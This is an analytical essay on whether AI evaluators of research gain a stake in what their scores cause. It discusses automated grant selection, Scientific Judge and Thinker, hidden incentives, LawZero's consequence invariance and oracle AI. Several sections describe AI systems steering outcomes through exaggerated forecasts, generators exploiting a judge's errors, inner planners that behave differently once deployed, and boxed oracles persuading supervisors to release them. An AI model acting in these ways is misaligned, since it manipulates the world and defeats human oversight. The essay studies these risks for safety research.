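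The foundation could fix this by asking the evaluator how much good a grant would do. The scores would then resemble the chess network's estimates, and the evaluator and selector together would respond to the consequences of funding. This would be a real step toward agency for the whole system. But the evaluator would still be estimating the effects of a grant, and it wouldn't have to consider the effects of its own score. If the foundation paid the losing applicant instead, the evaluator should still report the same estimate for each grant.

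*Selection vs Control*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two kinds of process. In selection, a process evaluates many options and keeps the best, as a search program does. In control, a system has to act as events unfold and can't go back to try something else, as with a thermostat or a guided missile. The chess program selects among legal moves, but every move it plays is final and leads to a new position, so by selecting repeatedly it controls the course of a game.

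The foundation's funding round is also selection, because the evaluator can score all four hundred questions without anyone carrying out a study, and the rejected questions remain available next year. It would become a form of control if the foundation used the results of each year's studies to adjust the next year's questions and scores, and kept adjusting until cancer research produced more breakthroughs. The target of that cycle would come from whoever set it up, and the evaluator could contribute to it while treating each list as an isolated task.

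### The best of a hundred

A foundation can use the same evaluator to rank questions for a programme officer, to fund the top question automatically, or to train a question generator. The officer can ignore the ranking if the top question looks silly. With automatic funding, nobody checks for the evaluator's mistakes before the grant is made, and the search makes those mistakes larger than they would be for a typical question.

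Suppose the foundation has 100 questions and one grant. Let the true significance *V* of each question follow a standard normal distribution, so that the average question has a value of 0 and about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The evaluator's score is

*S* = *V* + *E*

where the error *E* follows the same distribution as *V* and is independent of it. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the winning score averages

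2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5

Significance and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. On average, therefore, half of any question's score is real:

E[*V* | *S*] = *S*/2

The winner, with its score of 3.5, is worth only about 1.8. The same calculation for other list lengths gives these averages:

| Questions on the list | Winner's score | Winner's true significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
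| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The search works, since a question picked at random would be worth 0, but the overestimate grows along with the benefit. The evaluator scored each question without regard to the others, and the winner is likely to be one it happened to overrate. A board could therefore fund the winner and later find it to be worth half its score even though the evaluator had not promoted it. Suspecting the evaluator of promotion would be justified if it overrated questions more when its scores decided a grant than when they went into an archive.

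The foundation can correct the overestimate by halving every score. The winner's corrected score will then be right on average, and the ranking won't change. This simple correction fails if some questions are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the 100 questions come from a familiar field, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half from an unfamiliar one, where it is 2. True significance is distributed in the same way in both fields. The best-scoring question from each field would then look like this, on average:

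| Field | Highest score | True significance of that question |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 5.0 | 1.0 |

A selector that takes the highest score will almost always fund a question from the unfamiliar field and pass over a familiar one worth about twice as much. This happens because the selection rule ignores how uncertain each score is, though to the board it would look as if the evaluator preferred unfamiliar questions. If the foundation applied the right corrections for these amounts of error, multiplying the familiar scores by 0.8 and the unfamiliar ones by 0.2, the familiar question would usually have the higher score.

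Automatic selection also makes small changes in a score matter more. In the original example with equal errors, the top two scores differ by only about 0.5 on average, so an evaluator that wanted the second question to win could often succeed by modestly exaggerating its score. The same exaggeration would matter much less if a programme officer read the top ten and chose for herself.

This gives the foundation a good reason to run the consequence test before it automates the selection. Searching over more questions increases what a pursuer could gain by distorting its scores, but it doesn't turn an honest estimator into a pursuer.

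### Training a generator on the scores

A selector can only choose from the list it receives, but a developer who uses the scores to train the generator changes that list. Tong and colleagues did this with Scientific Thinker, a language model that reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. In one example, the paper was about whether a popular training method can take a language model beyond its original abilities. The Thinker proposed a bonus for solution attempts that looked promising but to which the original model would have assigned a low probability.

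The training data contain no correct answers, because nobody knows which follow-up would have the most impact. Instead, the Thinker writes several ideas about the same paper, and the Judge compares every pair. The reward for an idea is its win rate against the others:

*r*ᵢ = (number of wins for idea *i*) / (*G* − 1)

where *G* is the number of ideas. With eight ideas, there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The Thinker then learns from these rewards by the same method as the Judge.

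The 28 comparisons always produce 28 wins, so the average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. An idea needs only to beat the others from the same batch. The rewards can't show whether the Thinker is improving, so Tong and colleagues had to test that separately.

They trained Thinkers of two sizes on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025, using a 4-billion-parameter version of the Judge. They then had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compare each Thinker's ideas with those of the model it started from, and took a majority vote. The larger Thinker won for 81.5% of 200 test papers from the same months and 83.0% of 200 papers from August to December. The smaller one won for 76.5% and 76.0%, respectively.

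Tong and colleagues tested how much of this improvement came from what the Judge had learned about citations. They trained another large Thinker in the same way, but used the Judge's starting model to choose the winners. It won 73.0% of the comparisons for the earlier papers and 70.5% for the later ones. An untrained Thinker would be expected to win half, so more than 60% of the improvement appeared without any training on citations.

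Training the generator with the citation-trained Judge still worked better, though with 200 papers each percentage is uncertain by about 3 points. The untrained judge may have had a large effect because language models rate similar kinds of ideas highly, not because the ideas improved. A generator trained to score well with one model might then also score well with the three that judged the results. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed research and that language models may not fully measure its potential impact.

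The Thinker also improved against the three models' own ideas. Its average win rate for the earlier papers was 54.2%, up from 30.3% for its starting model, although it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. These comparisons have the same weakness, because language models judge which idea has more potential.

In this third use, the process that trains the Thinker does pursue high scores. If Tong and colleagues had rewarded the losing ideas, the process would have produced a Thinker that wrote ideas the Judge rejected, but the Judge would have returned the same verdict on any given pair. Training changes the Thinker's parameters and uses the Judge only to measure the results.

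It is less clear whether the finished Thinker pursues high scores. If someone replaced the Judge with an evaluator trained on biologists' opinions, a frozen Thinker would keep writing the kind of ideas the old Judge favoured. It might respond if the prompt described the change, and the foundation could test this by telling the Thinker that it would fund the losing ideas. In one example, the Thinker's reasoning includes a step headed "Testing academic value", which resembles a small search for a better idea. But the Thinker was told to propose an idea with high potential impact, so the step could also be a sensible way to follow that instruction.

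Training a generator also makes the evaluator's errors more dangerous than in the example with 100 questions. Those errors were random, so no question could be designed to have a large one. A generator, however, can learn which features the Judge overrates. If confident abstracts tend to win, the Thinker will write more of them, whether or not the ideas are any better. The Judge can be fooled this way repeatedly even if its only function is to identify the better idea.

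Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, uses a similar tournament without retraining a model. It compares research hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through simulated debates, and gives each one an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Other parts of the system refine the leading hypotheses and write new ones, which then enter the tournament. The cycle as a whole pursues high ratings, even if each comparison is only a judgment about two hypotheses. All of these parts run on Google's Gemini models, so the evaluator and the generator differ mainly in the instructions they receive.

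## Can training give the evaluator a stake in what its scores bring about?

Training changes an evaluator's parameters, whereas a search can use its scores without changing it. Developers repeatedly adjust a model and keep the adjustments that raise its reward, and many people who worry about AI expect enough of this optimization to give a model goals. They argue that a model that follows fixed rules earns reward only where the rules work, while a model that can work out what would earn reward, and then does it, also succeeds in situations nobody planned for. They therefore expect long training on difficult and varied tasks to favour models that pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

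Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't show what an evaluator would pursue. Intense training on old citation counts might only make a model very good at matching them. Training could give the model a stake in who receives a grant only if something about the training favoured one recipient over another, so we need to look at what the reward depends on.

### What the reward depends on

Suppose the foundation trains an evaluator to compare pairs of questions, including the water-filter question and the one about bacteria in Antarctic ice. Years ago, the board voted that the filter question matters more. If the foundation rewards agreement with that vote, choosing the filter question earns a reward of 1 and choosing the bacteria question earns 0. Because the vote is over, the evaluator can't change either reward.

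The foundation could instead fund a study on the basis of each verdict, wait five years, and give a reward of 1 if the study produced a significant result. Suppose a filter study has a 60% chance of doing so and a bacteria study has a 30% chance. We can then run the consequence test on the reward itself, by changing which question gets the money:

| What the foundation rewards | Who gets the money | Average reward for naming the filter | Average reward for naming the bacteria |
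|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the past vote | Winner | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with the past vote | Loser | 1 | 0 |
| A significant result from the funded study | Winner | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A significant result from the funded study | Loser | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Training selects verdicts for what they bring about when the reward comes from later results, because the verdict that gets the most reward then reverses if the funding rule is reversed. This doesn't happen when the reward comes from past votes, since the best verdict is the same whoever gets the money.

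Rewarding the evaluator for a rater's approval falls between these cases. If a programme officer reads and rates each verdict and its explanation, the reward depends on only one effect of the output, its effect on her opinion. The evaluator could get a higher reward by judging questions better or by writing explanations that flatter her. She might also pass on a goal of her own to the evaluator. If she knows that the loser gets the money and she wants the filter study to go ahead, she may give a high rating to a verdict for the bacteria.

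Rewards based on real results don't always give the evaluator a stake in what its scores bring about. The foundation could train the evaluator on grants the foundation made before the evaluator existed, using what each study found as the labels. The evaluator's scores could not have affected those findings, so training would not reward it for causing them. The danger arises when its scores can affect the results that determine its reward.

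Even then, the finished model may not pursue what the foundation rewarded. If the winner always got the money during training, a model could do well by always naming the question with the more promising study, and it might keep doing so after the foundation started funding losers. Training would be more likely to produce a model that pursues what the foundation rewarded if the funding rule varied and the model could see which rule applied. If each rule applied half the time, a model that ignored the rule would average 0.45 on this pair, while one that used it would average 0.6.

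### Rewarding accuracy after deployment

Rewarding an evaluator for accurate forecasts might not be safe once the foundation has started using it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explained why in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using the example of a program that recommends content and earns reward for predicting what people will click on. The program can do better by improving its predictions, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. For instance, inflammatory stories might attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which could look like an improvement in the program's accuracy.

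"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a learner responds to. An incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training.

Researchers built a very simple test to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best forecast is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that always predicts 0 for both has an average squared error of 2 per step. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number and can remove all its error on the other, for a total of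 about 1.25.

Ordinary training by gradient descent passed the test. Each adjustment depends only on the error at the current step, and exaggeration increases that error, so training removes it. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that had been exaggerating now faced an easier task, so it looked better than the others and was more likely to be copied. This could lead to high levels of failure, even though success was still measured by prediction error.

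A second test used reinforcement learning. An agent that was supposed to maximise only its immediate reward played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. It should always have defected, but some training methods produced agents that cooperated with their future selves. Limiting an agent to immediate rewards therefore didn't reliably hide the incentive to influence later ones.

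Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training produced recommenders that changed users' interests earlier, faster and by a larger amount. One remedy was to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

The foundation could create the same incentive without noticing. Suppose it trains twenty evaluators on past votes, lends each to a different charity for a year, and keeps the one whose forecasts were most accurate. Training didn't reward any of them for influence. But if one happened to favour fields where results are easy to forecast, its charity would have funded those fields and its forecasts would have been more accurate. If the foundation repeated the contest every year with slightly varied copies of the winner, it would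 be selecting for evaluators that make research more predictable.

These experiments were small, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the opportunities for influence into them. They show that selection among learners can reveal an incentive that gradient descent leaves hidden, but not how often this happens in practice.

### A matter of degree

The critic who proposed a classifier for chess moves doubted that a sharp line separates agents from other systems. One reply is that agency does come in degrees and is connected to the training signal. On this view, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if the reward depends on outcomes, if those outcomes unfold over a long time, if the model and the world respond to each other in a tight loop, and if much of the world lies between the model's outputs and the outcomes.

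Training methods vary in how much they reward a model for the effects of its outputs. One extreme would be a system that acts many times a second for years and is rewarded based on a company's share price. The other would be a model whose objective depends directly on its outputs, regardless of what they cause. Language models trained by reinforcement on fairly short tasks fall somewhere in between. However, even a model trained on fixed labels would be learning to imitate an agent if those labels were the share-price system's decisions.

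The foundation's five-year reward depends on distant outcomes but provides very little feedback. At ten grants a year, the foundation would need about 72,000 years to collect as many rewards as there are pairs in the Judge's training data. It would be tempted to use a quicker measure, such as press coverage, which may also be easier to influence.

The reply is that people often train a model until it is good enough, rather than stopping at a fixed amount of computing power. If agency helps with hard tasks, a training method that discourages it may need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra optimization could bring the agency back. For example, someone could sample a network's parameters at random until one network scores well. This involves no gradual training, but few people would consider the result safer. Whether the extra optimization outweighs the method's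 discouragement of agency may depend on the ability required, and it may take experiments to find out.

A developer who wants better verdicts from the same fixed labels has a reason to start from a larger language model. After Tong and colleagues applied their citation training to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, accuracy on the main test was 61.9% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 76.6% for the one with 7 billion, and 81.5% for the one with 32 billion. Nobody measured whether the larger models were also more agentic.

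### Forbidding rewards for consequences

LawZero wants to train AI without giving it any incentive to influence the world. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the project, Bengio (2025) set two conditions. First, the AI and the world should not influence each other during training, so developers shouldn't reward the AI for reducing the errors it makes after deployment. That reward would give it an incentive to bias its predictions in ways that led engineers to give it more computing power. Second, training should exclude anticipated interaction, in which a model works out how biased answers would change the world and make its later errors smaller.

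Bengio and colleagues turn this into a requirement on the objective, the rule for updating the model, and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. None of these may favour a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers, whether actual, predicted or desired. This would rule out the contest among twenty evaluators, even though each one's training was acceptable. The foundation could still ask a predictor what a grant would achieve. It could also add this year's results to the training data for a new predictor, as long as it didn't use them to choose among the existing ones.

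Because removing explicit signals may not be enough, Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence invariance. Imagine every possible history of the world, each with a prior probability. A shuffle σ rearranges these histories in a reversible way that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities. For example, if someone is going to toss a fair coin next year, a shuffle could swap each history in which it lands heads with a matching one in which it lands tails. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

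*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

Here *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the predictor gives to *y* when *x* is true, and σ*y* and σ*x* are the shuffled versions of *y* and *x*. An invariant predictor must therefore give heads and tails the same probability.

A training objective *J* is invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*), where σ*Q* is the predictor *Q* with its answers shuffled. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for predicting heads because heads would lead to money for a study the developer favours. Swapping heads and tails changes which predictors get the bonus, so the objective is not invariant. The training process must also be symmetric, so that a step from one predictor to another is exactly as probable as the step between their shuffled versions.

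Bengio and colleagues prove that the target of training, the Bayesian posterior, is invariant. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data. A shuffle preserves the prior and can't change the data, which belong to the past, so the posterior treats shuffled statements the same as the originals. They don't require every predictor during training to be invariant, because an untrained network makes lopsided errors by accident. Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that output 0.5 for every statement would also be invariant.

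### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the definition rules out with a random walk on a number line. At each turn, a marker moves one whole number to the right or left. The predictor announces the probability that the marker will move right, and any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could choose among them to steer the marker without losing accuracy.

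A predictor that steered toward +3 would announce a high probability of moving right from everywhere below 3, such as 0.7 at both +1 and −1. But swapping left and right throughout the future preserves the prior probabilities, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

If it outputs 0.7 at +1, it must output 0.3 at −1, and it must output 0.5 at 0. The table applies this rule to three ways of steering.

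| Where the predictor steers | Announcement at −1 | At 0 | At +1 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward +3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| Toward 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Toward the nearer of −3 and +3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry does not prevent steering toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It also allows a pull toward +3 on one side matched by an equal pull toward −3 on the other, which can still make a big difference. Suppose the marker starts at +1 and every push has the strength shown in the table. Without steering, it would reach +3 before −3 about 67% of the time. The forbidden predictor would raise this to 97%, and the predictor that steers toward the nearer target to 81%.

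The protection is stronger in another of their examples, where the positions form a circle and the starting point shifts randomly after deployment. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them.

The foundation's questions are much less symmetrical. Decades of records distinguish cancer research from research on water filters, so swapping the two in every possible future would almost certainly change the prior probabilities. The formal definition may therefore do little to stop a predictor from favouring cancer research. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the predictor's questions can express, and call this a critical caveat that they don't analyse. The protection also depends on the prior. In the random walk, the mirror symmetry relies on their assumption that all possible announcements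 are equally likely beforehand.

The property is also hard to test from a predictor's behaviour, because a tester has to find a shuffle that moves the relevant events before checking whether the predictor treats the two versions alike. Bengio and colleagues hope to secure the property through the design of the objective. They leave the exact relationship between the informal requirement and the formal definition to future work. The foundation's consequence test covers far less, but it requires only changing the announced funding rule.

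### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

In his talk, Bengio used the game of Go to argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. If only 1 move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Causing a harmful outcome while people try to prevent it would also take many well-chosen outputs, so predictors that can do it should be a tiny share of all possible predictors.

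Rarity isn't enough, though, since strong Go players are equally rare and training finds them when developers reward winning. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to argue both that dangerous predictors are rare and that training doesn't seek them out. Their theorem has a factor for each:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds too much compared with giving no answers.

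Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting the networks that random initialization could produce into narrow bands of networks that fit the training target about equally well. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common. The chance of getting one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection.

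The proof is short. At each step of training, the predictor belongs to some band. Within every band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the overall share can't exceed that. It is harder to justify small values for the two factors, which nobody can compute directly in practice.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within their model |
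| The inequality holds | Proved, if training can enrich dangerous predictors only by a limited factor |
| *R*_shell is small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires |
| *C*_bad is small | Argued from the absence of rewards for consequences |
| The posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, or checked for each use |

To illustrate why *R*_shell should be small, they imagine their predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

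Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number's size comes almost entirely from assuming that the errors are independent. A network that had learned a single general mistake, such as treating anything in a friendly tone as safe, could make all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in a million had a flaw like this and was dangerous as a result, *R*_shell would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous networks can be far less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely with little effect on their training score.

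In the thought experiment about sampling parameters at random until a network scores well, *R*_shell also limits how often the resulting network would be dangerous. Anyone who thinks the sampled network would be no safer than a trained one has reason to doubt that *R*_shell is small for very capable networks. Red-teaming could confirm this doubt by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R*_shell is small.

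LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". In the paper's first version, Bengio and colleagues wrote that their predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about, but in the version dated July 2026 they wrote that it "is given no stake". This small change fits the announcement's description, because the new wording describes what training omits and leaves open the possibility that a network might acquire a stake anyway.

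### A planner inside the network

An inner optimizer is a process that develops inside a trained network and searches for outputs that serve an objective of its own. Suppose a predictor contains a planner whose objective is to make accurate forecasts over the long run. Steering the world toward predictable outcomes would serve that objective, and the planner's search finds this strategy. During training the planner can't affect the data, so it forecasts as accurately as it can, and a score on fixed labels can't distinguish the predictor from one that would never steer. The steering starts only after the foundation puts the predictor to use.

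Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever causes the wrong answers. An inner optimizer would still need a coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgments to cause serious harm, and they have argued that such patterns are rare in every band. Their predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

Their reply also relies on a component called the Explainer, which proposes statements in ordinary language that might explain a prediction. The predictor then estimates the probability of each statement, and people can inspect the result. A planner would have to appear in these explanations or keep giving wrong answers, which the training objective penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that are never put into words. This is part of the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in the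 title of Bengio's talk.

Their reply is strongest for questions that appear in training. A predictor without memory can't answer a question honestly in training and then answer the same question dishonestly later. But it might recognise questions that arise only after deployment, perhaps from the dates in them, and give wrong answers only to those. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum total weight to questions whose answers could affect the harm. Within that total, the questions that show the predictor has been deployed could still receive very little weight.

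Training is gradual, which is another reason to doubt that such a planner would develop. Before a network contained a planner that could always detect when it was in training, it would probably contain less reliable ones that sometimes got this wrong. These would bias some forecasts during training, and gradient descent would weaken them because of the avoidable error. But an early planner might be too weak to find any way of influencing the world. It would then make no such errors, so gradient descent would have nothing to correct before the planner became more capable.

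Fixed labels are also compatible with a network that predicts well in training and prints only error messages afterwards, though nobody expects that. To expect a planner, we need a reason to think training favours planners. The usual reason is that general-purpose planning helps with very hard prediction problems. Predicting which of two papers is cited more may not be hard enough for this to matter, since the Judge's starting model was already fairly good at it.

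### What this means for Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues compare their method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, with two established kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewards a model according to people's preferences, and the other checks its answers against known solutions or tests. They consider checkable rewards hard to apply to open-ended tasks such as scientific judgment. But once they had turned citation counts into labels, they could check the Judge's verdicts as easily as answers to arithmetic problems, so the rewards were as fixed as those for agreeing with the board's past votes.

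The use of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't settle whether the Judge has a stake in grants. Bengio and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning whose reward creates a preference for future states of the world, and the Judge's reward doesn't do this. The Judge learns to produce some text for its effects, because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict and training reinforces reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. But the only effect of that reasoning that training rewards is the correct choice between A and B.

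A developer could select a Judge for the effects of its verdicts without changing the reward used to train it. The Judge's verdicts serve as rewards for Scientific Thinker, so the developer could train a Thinker with each of several Judges and keep the Judge whose Thinker wrote the best ideas. Population-based training similarly selected learners that had made their own tasks easier. If evaluators' scores help decide which research gets funded, future citation counts will also depend partly on those scores, which may become self-fulfilling.

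A bigger uncertainty is what the Judge learned before its citation training. It started from a pretrained language model, which LawZero's design doesn't allow a predictor to do. Bengio and colleagues would accept experiments that start this way, but only as evidence about how their approach compares with others.

The Judge's standard training prompt contains nothing about a verdict's consequences, so no reward depended on how the Judge responds to a sentence such as "the loser gets the money". Its response to that sentence would probably come largely from the starting model. The penalty that kept the Judge close to that model would also have helped preserve any inherited tendency to favour one recipient over another.

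In other results from Tong and colleagues, citation training raised Llama3.1-8B's score on the main test from 46.3% to 57.9% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 50.2% to 76.6%. Qwen gained more than twice as much, though the two models were similar in size and started with similar scores. This suggests that citation training doesn't erase the differences between starting models, although the scores measure accuracy rather than goals.

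The citation training gave the Judge no stake in who gets a grant, but that doesn't rule out a stake left over from its earlier training. LawZero's solution would be to train an evaluator from scratch on text that a program has sorted into facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues argue, but haven't yet tested, that such a model could in principle predict text as well as an ordinary language model, because the sorting adds information about sources without removing any.

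## Can an evaluator that only answers questions still steer research?

One old proposal for making a powerful AI system safe is to let it only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call such a system an Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future and might have flawed goals, and examined whether restricting its actions would help. They thought even this narrow approach presented considerable challenges.

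Scientific Judge fits their definition of an oracle because it can only write some reasoning and name A or B. But that definition, like that of a tool AI, doesn't restrict how the system selects its outputs, so an oracle could still have goals.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider the second possibility. Even a perfectly boxed oracle gives people answers, and a clever enough one might use them to flatter, bribe or blackmail someone into giving it more control. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the oracle persuaded their supervisors to release them surprisingly often. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst, modelling the oracle as a reward-maximising agent for which at least one available answer leads to escape. This assumption is sensible when designing for the hardest case, but it isn't evidence about what the Judge is like.

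The foundation has already promised to allocate money according to the research evaluator's scores. The evaluator therefore affects which studies take place without having to persuade anyone, even if it is accurate and has no aim of influencing research.

### Scores that help make themselves true

A high score can bring a question a grant and more readers, which lead to citations, and those citations may become labels for the next evaluator. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a synthesis from January 2026, describes the same cycle, in which a model's predictions influence its environment and the changed environment generates the data for retraining. The synthesis treats such effects as common wherever predictions concern people.

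*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument that reliable economic forecasting is impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was supposed to predict. Three other scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction.

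We can find such a prediction for the foundation. Take small trials of water filters, and suppose that 20% of them lead to highly cited papers if nobody publishes a score. Publishing a score *s* between 0 and 1 raises the chance to

0.2 + 0.6*s*

A score is self-consistent if it equals a trial's chance of leading to a highly cited paper once the score is published. Solving *s* = 0.2 + 0.6*s* gives *s* = 0.5. If the foundation announces 0.5, half of the trials will lead to highly cited papers.

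An evaluator can arrive at 0.5 without knowing that its scores have any effect. The first version learns from trials that nobody scored, so it announces 0.2. Its scores attract some attention, and 32% of the new trials do well. The foundation trains the next version on those results, and so on:

| Version | Score it gives | Share that become highly cited |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.39 |
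| Third | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Tenth | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training rewarded each version only for matching a finished record, but together the ten versions have raised the share of highly cited trials from 20% to 50%. The tenth version is accurate, so anyone who compared its scores with the outcomes would find nothing wrong. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) observe that true predictions are hard to fault, yet people often regard self-fulfilling ones with suspicion. They think the suspicion is justified, and that automated prediction makes the problems with such predictions worse.

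An evaluator's influence can also make it look accurate. Suppose two filter trials are equally promising, but the evaluator arbitrarily gives one a score of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Their chances of becoming highly cited then become 0.56 and 0.44. If exactly one becomes highly cited, it will be the higher-scored trial about 62% of the time, even though the scores reflected no real difference between them. The Judge's accuracy on its benchmark doesn't have this problem, because the test papers collected their citations without its influence. A future benchmark might, if it used papers from studies that the Judge had helped to select.

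In this example, retraining gradually removes arbitrary differences because each difference in scores produces a smaller difference in outcomes. The 0.2 gap between the scores becomes a 0.12 gap in the results, then 0.072 after another round. A funding cutoff can have the opposite effect. Suppose the foundation funds every question that scores at least 0.5, and that 70% of funded questions and 30% of unfunded ones lead to highly cited papers. Both 0.7 and 0.3 are then self-consistent. If the first evaluator gives filter trials 0.55, they get funded and the next version learns to give them 0.7. If it gives them 0.45, later versions will give them 0.3 for as long as the rule lasts. A slight bias inherited from a language model could determine which happens.

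Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues studied this kind of repeated retraining in 2020. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), their analysis doesn't cover cases where predictions affect the world very strongly. A later result by Farina and Perdomo covers these cases for "no-regret" learners, whose average loss ends up nearly as low as that of the best single model they could have used throughout. If such a learner deploys a series of models and then picks one of them at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond. But the learner may have to deploy a great many models first. A foundation that waits five years for citations would need 50 years to observe the results of ten deployments in sequence.

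Stability also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that operate well on the data they induce. An evaluator that gives filter trials 0.3 under the cutoff rule meets that standard even though the villagers still don't get their filter.

### Why a forecaster might exaggerate

So far, nothing has chosen a score for its effects. Now suppose a forecaster knows how people respond to its scores and publishes whichever one maximises its expected log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If *c* is the chance that a trial leads to a highly cited paper, the expected log score is

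*c* ln *s* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *s*)

If nobody reacted to the forecast, *c* would be fixed and the forecaster would do best by announcing *c*. Here, *c* is 0.2 + 0.6*s*, so the forecaster can change it:

| Published score | Resulting chance | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.689 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.679 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.677 |

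The honest score of 0.5 does worse than any other score in the table. The forecaster does best by announcing about 0.83, which overstates the resulting chance of 0.70 by 13 percentage points. When the chance is 0.5, even a forecaster that knows it exactly can expect no better than −0.693. Pushing the chance up to 0.70 makes the outcome more predictable, which raises the expected score by about 0.08. The exaggeration needed to do this lowers it by about 0.05, leaving a net gain of about 0.03.

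The forecaster would do equally well by announcing 0.17 and steering researchers away from the question, since a likely failure is as predictable as a likely success. Its score depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on whether the research is significant. It can still turn a small difference between two kinds of research into a large one, because that makes both easier to forecast. If some trials start from a baseline of 0.22 and others from 0.18, their self-consistent scores are 0.55 and 0.45. The forecaster would do best by announcing about 0.87 for the first group and 0.13 for the second, and the resulting chances would be 0.74 and 0.26.

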